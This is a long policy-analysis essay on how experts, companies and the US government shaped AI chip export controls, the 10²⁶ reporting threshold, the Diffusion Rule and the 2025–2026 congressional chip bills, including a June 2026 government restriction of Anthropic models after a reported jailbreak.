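Decisions that hurt the company's business are more informative. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, and Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by doing so, though he gives no figure. In June 2026 he proposed compulsory outside testing of advanced models and a government power to block dangerous releases. These measures could delay Anthropic's products. But the proposal doesn't restrict Anthropic until it becomes law, and Anthropic might expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

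Anthropic also uses the same language as its hawkish allies. In December 2025 its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee under the title *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. This may be the most effective way to argue for chip controls in Washington, but it makes Anthropic's influence very hard to separate from theirs.

### When the government restricted Anthropic's models

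Within days of Amodei's proposal for a power to block dangerous models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said it could not identify and block foreign users in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It announced this on 12 June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

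*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes what led to the order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily, but he refused, saying that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify it. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, so Jassy's part is hard to explain as simple sabotage of a rival.

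White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models, but settled for less after security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, but reserved the right to reconsider. By then Anthropic had blocked the original jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

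The first part of this story supports the view that states decide. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion the month before, yet it could not keep its newest models available once the government objected. Its structural power may have helped afterwards, but outsiders cannot tell what ended the controls, because within those 18 days a legal technology firm sued, four House members from both parties demanded an explanation, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The British government later began to study the consequences of losing access to American models, according to Kahn.

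In June 2026 the government showed that it could stop a company from offering a model because of a safety flaw, a power that safety advocates had asked for. But it had published no standard for deciding when to use that power. Amodei accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, also criticised the lack of clear standards. A researcher who recorded only whether the government had blocked a model would count this as a success for people who opposed how it was done.

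The administration may also have had other reasons to act against Anthropic. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating the company as a supply-chain risk. But later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed. Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain that request. It seems more likely that the government wanted control over powerful models and had not yet decided on a procedure.

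The Washington Examiner piece treats the June order as a punishment that Anthropic brought on itself by asking for export controls and warning about AI. The warnings may have made officials quicker to act. But the reported cause was a jailbreak, and the government had its export powers before Anthropic existed.

### When advocates should win

On this view, safety advocates would probably do best on chip exports, where hawks want similar rules, and on domestic rules that write leading companies' existing practices into law. They would probably lose when they have no such allies, for example if they ask for a cap on training compute or a licence for every large training run. Even the rules they won would probably be narrowed during drafting. Tracking requirements would apply to exported chips but not to American data centres, and disclosure duties would stay while powers to stop a training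 run were removed.

The prediction is too easy to confirm unless researchers name the relevant allies before the outcome is known. AI companies disagree so much that almost any rule has at least one large supporter. The 2025 Banks bill, for example, failed even though hawks, Microsoft and Amazon supported it. Someone who believes companies and states decide can explain the failure by saying that Nvidia and the White House were stronger, but only after seeing who won. A more useful version would predict that no export rule survives the president's determined opposition, whoever else supports it.

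A binding limit on domestic developers would be strong evidence against this view if hawks had not asked for it and the largest companies had opposed it throughout. The European Union is a good place to look for such a limit because it has fewer leading AI developers whose investment it could lose. In the United States, a clause in a chip bill that only safety advocates wanted would also be evidence against this view if it stayed in the bill despite hawks' attempts to remove it.

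## Whether experts caused the first rules, 2022 to 2025

Expert influence should be easiest to find in three rules on compute that the Biden administration made without a vote in Congress: the chip export controls of October 2022, the reporting threshold of October 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped chip exports by country. Specialists worked on all three, but only the export controls outlasted the change of president, so expert involvement alone can't explain why those controls lasted.

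### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a rule that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would deny most of these licences by default. The rule also restricted machines for making advanced chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and help from Americans to China's most advanced chip factories. It covered many chips made abroad with American technology, under a provision called the foreign direct product rule.

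The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of citizens as the official reasons for the rule, but not accidents or loss of control. BIS cited urgency for not seeking comments on the controls on chipmaking machines before issuing them. It accepted comments on the whole rule until 12 December, two months after issuing it and too late to shape the original text.

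Researchers had published part of the idea almost three years earlier. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified lithography machines as a key constraint on Chinese chipmaking. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could hardly build or maintain advanced factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell it the equipment. Saif Khan worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

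The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, made a similar proposal in 2021. It wanted all three countries to refuse licences by default for exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commissioners.

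The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account of what happened once several of these people joined the government. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra from CSET, and Chris McGuire from the NSCAI, had joined the Biden administration. CSET alumni worked across the National Security Council and the White House science office. Chhabra got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to support the plan. President Biden approved it by early 2022, and in August officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

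This chain is unusually complete except at the start. The Wire China reports that the new staff were told as early as the presidential transition to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment, but it does not identify who told them or why. If the CSET reports persuaded Jake Sullivan, the incoming national security adviser, to support controls, the research was decisive. But he may already have wanted controls and hired people who knew how to write them, in which case the experts were helping an ally, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

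A comparison of the proposals with the policy gives some clues:

| Question | Published proposals, 2019 to 2021 | Policy in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should refuse to sell chipmaking machines? | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together | The United States at once, its allies later |
| How far behind should China stay? | Two generations (NSCAI) | As far as possible |
| What about AI itself? | Control chips as well as machines (CSET); be "judicious" with controls on AI technology (NSCAI) | Refuse most licences for the most powerful AI chips |

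The entry on judicious controls comes from NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021). The Financial Express describes the two-generation lead as a long-standing practice of regulators that NSCAI wanted to make official. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (16 September 2022), Sullivan rejected that practice for advanced logic and memory chips and called for "as large of a lead as possible".

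So the aim went beyond what the commission had recommended in public. Politicians may have gone further than the experts advised, or the experts may have become more ambitious once they were in office. Former officials recall that Biden asked for narrow, "surgical" controls but also told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. Their account fits both explanations.

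The administration may have targeted AI chips as well as chip factories because officials believed in scaling laws, the fairly predictable gains from training models with more compute. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) says that officials were following this research closely and that it led them to see hardware as the main limit on progress. That is plausible, because a ban on the best chips would achieve little if hardware hardly mattered. But the article names no official who held this belief, and BIS wrote about supercomputers and weapons rather than larger training runs. A White House memo from before early 2022 that used scaling laws to justify the chip limits would be much better evidence.

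### A policy that had already begun

The United States was restricting China's chip industry well before these experts took office. President Trump's 2017 security strategy treated China's economic rise as a military threat, according to Phenomenal World. In 2018 his administration began pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. CSET opened in 2019, so its reports cannot have caused that early pressure.

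The next steps also came before the Biden team took office. In 2019 the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence, but some suppliers avoided this by arguing that their goods were not shipped from the United States. In 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan. McGuire told The Wire China that the outside analysts saw where China depended on others, while the Trump administration showed that the government had the legal tools to exploit that dependence.

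Intelligence reports may have mattered more than think-tank papers. Ana Swanson and Edward Wong of the New York Times begin their October 2022 article, republished by the NZ Herald, with reports that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop hypersonic weapons and to try to break American encryption. They also say the war in Ukraine and Chinese military actions around Taiwan helped the plan gain momentum.

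The large Chinese exercises around Taiwan could only have affected the timing of the controls, because they followed Nancy Pelosi's visit on 2 August 2022, months after Biden had approved the controls. A former official told The Wire China much the same. The effect of Russia's invasion is less clear. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan reportedly asked why the government should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, which suggests that the China plan came first. The Russian sanctions could still have given officials more confidence in the China plan. Sullivan cited them in his September speech as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary.

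But the 2022 controls also broke with earlier policy. After the Cold War, export controls mostly covered listed goods that were useful for weapons and avoided singling out countries, as a former practitioner explained in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the 2022 controls as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. The first Trump administration had blocked particular companies and machines, whereas the new rule applied to AI chips for all of China.

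Without CSET and the NSCAI, the United States would probably still have kept tightening controls on Chinese chipmaking, but a ban on the best AI chips as early as 2022 seems much less likely. That ban needed people who thought AI depended on hardware, knew the supply chain in detail, and had enough authority to bring several departments together.

It is harder to say whether this was a success for AI safety. In their published work, the CSET researchers argued mostly for keeping democracies ahead of China. Palmer (2023), in *'An Act of War'*, quotes Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, who noted that the technologies the government wanted to deny China would also drive future economic growth. Denying China those technologies is a far broader aim than preventing accidents. Not everyone at CSET endorsed the result. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking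 ban on Nvidia AI chip*, reported that Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had "mixed feelings" about the controls. She was still unsure whether they were wise, but opposed reversing them because the harm from alerting China was already done.

Critics suspect a commercial motive instead. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET. CSET's main funder got its money from an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported chip controls and now has Chhabra leading its national security work. But Khan had argued for controls on chipmaking tools by December 2019, more than a year before the Anthropic investment. The records also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so CSET's donors did not end up paying for his time in the White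 House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

### Companies and allies redraw the line

Officials knew which technology to restrict, but not exactly where to set the limit. Nvidia soon designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just below the rule's limits so that it could keep selling to China. According to CSIS, BIS later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS banned them in October 2023, but by then DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

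The agencies argued over the new limit for months. According to The Wire China, Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the three other agencies involved and the White House overruled it. This is useful evidence because the dispute was over a technical number, where experts should matter most. But all sides had technical staff, and the result also depended on Commerce being outnumbered.

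Chip companies that accepted the government's goal seem to have had more say in the details of the controls. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the largest American makers of chipmaking machines, lobbied hard against the controls but also co-operated with officials up to a point. One person familiar with the talks said that this persuaded many in government that narrow rules would work, and that the companies kept a great deal of their Chinese business. Nvidia was less successful. A former senior Commerce official recalled that the company wanted no limit at all. The official thought Nvidia might have done better by arguing over where to set one.

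Nvidia lost less business than a "ban" would imply. Its sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13% because its sales elsewhere grew faster. That growth may have made the early controls easier for officials to defend.

Allies joined for reasons that had little to do with research. Khan and Flynn had correctly named Japan and the Netherlands as the countries whose co-operation was essential, but it took American pressure to get it. Officials negotiated with both governments for months before the rule, and when the two hesitated, the United States went ahead alone. The talks then sped up, and by the end of January 2023 both had agreed to follow. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep AI from China's military, but that it was also following the United States because it could accept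 lost profits more easily than a conflict with Washington. The Dutch and Japanese controls remained looser than the American ones.

### RAND and the 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This requirement was a small part of the order, which, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), also covered privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI. The White House evidently had many reasons to issue the order, so the question is who influenced the reporting requirement in particular.

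RAND is the main candidate for expert influence on the first rules. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House, where he had worked with Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist. On 19 September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of advanced AI, especially biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said at the hearing that the testimony underscored his fears, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

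In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had given the White House substantial drafts and had worked particularly on section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting duty. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and added that the order contained all six policy recommendations from Alstott's testimony. RAND's spokesperson had described a smaller role, saying RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

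These versions are compatible, since an initial recommendation can be a long draft, but they imply different amounts of influence. If White House staff had already decided to require reports and asked RAND for wording, RAND saved them time. If nobody had considered requiring reports until RAND's draft arrived, RAND deserves most of the credit for the requirement.

The timing weakens the six-out-of-six match as evidence of influence. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably written much of the text. RAND may have recommended in public what it had already suggested in private, or what it knew was coming. Cruz also counted only what Alstott had asked for that day. Alstott had drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI the previous spring, and Matheny had recommended licensing to Congress, but the order required companies to report their largest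 training runs, not to obtain permission for them.

Cruz thought the order would protect established AI companies, and he noted that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, had told Politico that Matheny had no financial interest in the company and that RAND did not let funders influence its analysis. Anthropic's stated position also does not fit well with the theory that RAND was promoting licensing to serve the company. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it.

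The most important missing fact is where the figure of 10²⁶ came from. Cruz's letter links RAND to section 4 but not to that figure. A dated RAND draft containing it would be strong evidence that RAND's experts set the design. If the draft had a different number or none, officials, other advisers or AI companies may have chosen 10²⁶.

In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND's researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the involvement of experts had become a reason to attack the rule, since Cruz spent much of his letter on RAND's donors, staff and government contracts and very little on whether the government should know about large training runs.

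### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024, many officials feared that China was getting restricted chips through other countries. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the Diffusion Rule, told The Wire China that both parties saw this as the biggest risk. In December, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) described plans for worldwide caps on AI chip sales, with particular attention to Southeast Asia and the Gulf.

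BIS issued the rule in January 2025, days before Biden left office. Close allies could still buy chips fairly freely, China remained shut out, and most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful AI models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. This control was probably closest to what safety advocates wanted, because a stolen or leaked model can be misused anywhere.

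The link to outside research is much weaker for the country caps than for the 2022 controls. The Wire China names the institutions behind the earlier policy but none behind the caps. Political pressure is the obvious rival explanation. In 2023, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a review criticising BIS for putting companies' commercial interests before national security. In October 2024, news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. With only weeks left in office, the administration had good reason to hurry, whether or not it had new advice.

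The rule's central difficulty, as Horowitz himself described it, was that the more American chips went abroad, the more China could divert, but tighter limits might send buyers to Chinese suppliers. Opponents focused on the lost buyers. Mathis's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* cites the analyst Karl Freund, who warned that Chinese chips might be the best or only choice for developers in Africa, South America and Asia. The European Union and Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, were also unhappy with the rule.

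Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper review by legislators. The complaint was self-interested but partly fair. Working quickly and privately had helped experts surprise Nvidia in 2022, but it also meant that affected companies and countries had no part in the compromise and no reason to defend it.

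There was little evidence at the time for the fear of Chinese competition. In July 2025, AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips outside China. It was for 3,000 processors in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expected China to make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Supporters of the caps could reasonably argue that the United States had time to be strict. Opponents could answer that buyers plan years ahead and would not wait for American permission.

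The new administration accepted the opponents' case. In May 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the rule had to be withdrawn because it hindered legitimate sales to the rest of the world. Five days later, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. BIS formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the related exemptions on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

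Nvidia wanted this outcome, but Sacks and his colleagues already had their own reason to sell more chips abroad, because they wanted American technology to become the world's standard. The evidence of Nvidia's influence is stronger for the August 2025 deal that let it sell the H20, a less powerful chip, to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. After Nvidia's chief executive made a personal appeal, the president called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this closely resembled Nvidia's private arguments.

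The concern behind the Diffusion Rule remained after the rule ended. In the same document that ended the rule in November 2026, BIS introduced licence requirements for several Southeast Asian countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

### Goal, design or justification

Experts probably had the most influence on the design of these rules. They explained which machines China could not replace and wrote a plan that several departments could carry out. They did not create the goal of keeping China behind in chips, which the government had been pursuing since at least 2018. They may have made that goal more ambitious and extended it to AI, but the evidence for this is weaker, since Sullivan and Biden could have wanted the same thing without them.

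The 2022 rule's choice of targets closely followed experts' analysis of the supply chain. It would not have done so if experts had only supplied a respectable reason for a decision already made. Some people still think the security argument was mainly a justification. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition, and that the Chinese military would use AI whether or not China could buy the H20.

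RAND probably helped with the wording of the 2023 threshold and perhaps with the whole reporting requirement, but nobody has shown that it chose the number. The public record does not show that research from outside government influenced the Diffusion Rule's caps. The case for expert influence is therefore good for the 2022 controls, plausible for the 2023 threshold and weak for the Diffusion Rule. Haas's theory of epistemic communities would predict roughly this order, because the 2022 controls came before companies had learned what they stood to lose.

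His theory also predicts that ideas last once officials have built them into institutions, but that prediction held up less well. According to Lawfare, Congress had given the executive broad power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That power let BIS act in 2022 and the next administration change course, both without a new law, and an executive order is even easier to undo.

The 2022 controls lasted much better than the Diffusion Rule, although both rested on the same kind of legal power, so legal form can't be the whole explanation. The difference was outside support, which the reporting threshold and the country caps lacked. Members of both parties in Congress had welcomed the 2022 controls, and Republicans had wanted them stricter. Even the surviving controls became negotiable, as the H20 deal showed.

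The experts also left or lost their jobs. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, who had been appointed by him months earlier to run technology policy at the National Security Council. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had been central to designing the controls. BIS lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. Several officials blamed this loss of expertise for the administration's failure to issue many of the expected controls.

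Policy stalled when the experts were gone, which suggests that they mattered, but the president also wanted a trade deal with China at the time, and that could have stalled it anyway. In November 2026 the administration issued a strict and highly technical rule without most of the people who had designed the earlier controls. Those particular experts were evidently not essential, although their successors could build on the earlier rules.

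### Records that would settle it

The most valuable documents would be the instruction to begin work on chip controls during the 2020–21 transition and whatever its author had been reading. Successive drafts would show when the plan expanded from chipmaking machines to include AI chips. If Commerce officials had proposed a ban on AI chips for all of China before the CSET researchers arrived, the researchers contributed labour more than ideas. If the ban first appeared in a memo by Khan or Chhabra and other officials initially resisted it, the case that experts caused the rule would be very strong.

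To learn whether experts caused the threshold, researchers need RAND's drafts, the White House's replies, and any earlier versions with other numbers. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, identify everyone who had worked on the order, and list meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The answers would help even people who reject his theory of censorship. White House calendars should also show when AI companies met the drafters, which matters because a company could have suggested a number without putting it in writing.

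For the Diffusion Rule, the important records are the first proposal for country caps and the calculations behind the caps. Records of Sacks's meetings with Nvidia, Oracle and foreign governments in early 2025 would help show whether lobbying ended the rule or only encouraged people who already disliked it.

Many of these papers will stay closed for years. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting records from the Biden White House in January 2030, and some categories can remain restricted for longer. Until then, interviews are the best source. The most useful witnesses may be officials who lost the internal arguments, such as those at Commerce who wanted a looser chip limit in 2023, because they know who defeated them and have less reason to flatter the winners.

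## Why Congress dropped chip limits in 2025 and moved towards them in 2026

Executive officials made the three Biden rules without needing a vote in Congress. In 2025 and 2026, legislators tried to put chip limits into law through the annual defence bill. They dropped their main proposal in December 2025, but a year later congressional leaders agreed to include three proposals. The president, the main corporate opponent and several of the sponsors were the same both times, so comparing the two attempts is a fairly good way to find out why the outcomes differed.

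Both contests depended on how the House and Senate reconciled their defence bills. Each chamber writes its own bill, and then party leaders and committee chairs negotiate a single text in private. Each chamber votes on that text as a whole, so negotiators can drop a provision without anyone voting against it. According to Eastland, the White House usually lobbies for its last changes during these negotiations.

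### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's campaign

Senator Banks's 2025 bill, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to buyers in China. Chipmakers could still have exported, with a licence, any chips that no American company wanted. Banks called the bill an "America First" measure and promoted it on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. China hawks supported it, as did Microsoft and Amazon, which would have been among the first to be offered the chips. The Senate included it in its defence bill.

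Nvidia stood to sell as much as $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year. It responded to the bill with a campaign that blamed it on "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear AI could destroy humanity, and portrayed it as a product of left-wing paranoia. That description did not fit a conservative Republican's bill, and it shocked the bill's Republican supporters.

Nvidia had a reason to exaggerate when it credited safety advocates with so much influence. Republicans who would hesitate to oppose a bill against China might be happy to oppose one they associated with the left. The label could also make hawks wary of their allies. The label did not defeat the bill on its own, since the Senate kept the measure after the campaign had begun.

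The White House's help probably mattered more. On 3 December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and several Republican senators in Washington. Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress planned to drop the chip limits, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The negotiators may well have decided before the meeting, so it may not have caused the change.

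Huang had not won over every Republican. Senator John Kennedy told reporters that day, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source", and Bannon called him an "arms merchant". On 4 December six senators from both parties introduced another bill, the SAFE Chips Act. It would have made officials reject licences for chips more powerful than those already allowed, for at least 30 months. It would also have required 30 days' notice to Congress before any change to the export rules. The 2026 bills again included a temporary ban and a larger role for Congress.

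### The H20 and H200 decisions

While Congress debated priority access, the president was deciding which chips China could buy. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. That stopped sales until the administration changed its mind in the summer. The 15% deal that followed in August also covered AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

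In December the president went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip that is one generation behind the Blackwell chips Nvidia was then selling to American customers. Safety groups and hawks had lost twice in a month, first in Congress and then at the White House.

Officials promised strict conditions on the H200 sales. A year later, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told four members of Congress how officials drew up those conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony. Early in 2026, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and they returned edits. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, then asked Teter to join a call with several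 US agencies and summarise the Chinese companies' position.

Commerce replied that agencies had long discussed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result protected national security. Nobody has shown that officials accepted any of the edits, so this is evidence of access more than influence. Comparing the first and final conditions would show whether they did. Even so, companies that the conditions were meant to constrain could comment on them through the seller, while safety groups and most of Congress did not even know how many chips Commerce had approved.

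Nvidia's critics suspect that gifts helped too. The company reportedly gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. The timing is consistent with a favour, but the president already wanted American technology to become the world's standard, which could also explain the approval.

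### Would a ban help Huawei?

Nvidia's main argument against controls is that they protect its Chinese competitors. Chinese developers who can't buy AI chips from Nvidia, it argues, will buy them from Huawei, which can use the money and experience to improve its chips, sell them in other countries and eventually set the standards that developers follow. Nvidia meanwhile loses revenue that would have paid for research. On this view, controls give the United States a few years of advantage but leave it facing a stronger rival later.

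Some evidence supports this. When Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, listed its shares in December 2025, the price rose by 500%. Shares in Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, had risen by 144% over the year. Investors evidently expected Chinese chipmakers to do well, but they could have been counting on Chinese government support as much as on US restrictions.

One weakness in Nvidia's argument is that the Chinese government can keep customers for Huawei whatever Congress decides. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that Nvidia and AMD were seeking import licences from China as well as export licences from the United States. Even after the United States approved sales of H200s and similar chips, none had shipped by May 2026.

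Hawks also reply that the controls are working, citing testimony that export limits have slowed China's progress on AI chips. Experts in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* said Nvidia's chips still gave faster results and Chinese alternatives cost more and used more power. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Chinese developers were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Few companies would smuggle those chips or rent them abroad if Huawei's were just as good.

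But Nvidia's supporters can cite the same evasion to argue that controls leak, and that tighter ones may leak too. Both sides could be right, because leaky controls can still make computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without stopping Chinese developers altogether.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years will care mainly about who has the best chips now, and may accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s, while those who expect a long commercial contest will worry more about Huawei. Many safety advocates expect advanced AI soon, which gives them a reason to side with the hawks even if Nvidia's forecast is correct.

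### The three bills of 2026

Banks and Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales, let Congress block licences for China and similar countries, and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to them. Senator Dave McCormick backed provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely.

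Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months. Her sources said the bills changed very little in the final negotiations. The two reports may refer to different clauses, or someone may have won a large concession before those negotiations. Either way, the ban would match the president's repeated support for keeping Blackwell chips from China. It would not by itself reverse his decision on the H200.

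Besides requiring location or inventory tracking, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet Nvidia had introduced its own tracking software in 2025, and by November 2026 the software covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That weakens the objection, but software that works for willing customers may not find a chip whose owner is hiding it.

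The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to align export controls. If the negotiations failed, the United States would apply its own controls to those countries' companies. ASML could lose substantial sales, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. American toolmakers could gain, because looser Dutch and Japanese rules have let foreign competitors sell machines to China that American companies cannot.

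The MATCH Act is also the best reply to Nvidia's argument about Huawei. Huawei would gain much less from a protected market if it could not buy the machines needed to supply it. The Standard reports that supporters expect the bill to make it harder for China to develop rivals to Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia might even benefit.

None of the three bills would limit what American companies can train. At the hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that the country needed to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she then argued for chip controls by saying that nobody wanted China's military to use American AI, whatever they thought about regulating AI in general. Her argument is a good example of how a legislator who shares some of the safety advocates' aims makes the case to colleagues who do not. Her full opening statement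 is in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

### From July to December 2026

The bills were well advanced before the scandal. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was about to add all three to its defence bill. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. In September, Nvidia and AMD urged the administration to press Congress to drop the chip provisions, according to a Politico report summarised by Asianet Newsable. They mainly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. So far, the contest looked much like the one in 2025, with chip provisions in the Senate's bill and Nvidia asking the White House to get them removed.

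Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting some of them to China. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang later testified that Nvidia did so after Megaspeed refused to let it open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

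The investigation also became part of the scandal. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Teter testified that Kessler had let him speak to the enforcement officials, who told him that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual."

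On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair but said he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed says it follows the law.

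| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | House Armed Services Committee approves its defence bill |
| Mid-July | Senate text takes in chip export language |
| Late September | Nvidia and AMD lobby the administration to have it removed |
| 29 October | The Times publishes its report on Megaspeed |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
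| 16 November | BIS issues its remote-access rule, in force from 19 November |
| 19 November | Mast releases the H200 licensing records |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang after pressure from President Trump, and Commerce restricts exports to Megaspeed |
| 30 November | Nvidia announces mandatory tracking for some foreign customers |
| 3 December | Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee, and its chair agrees to include the three bills |

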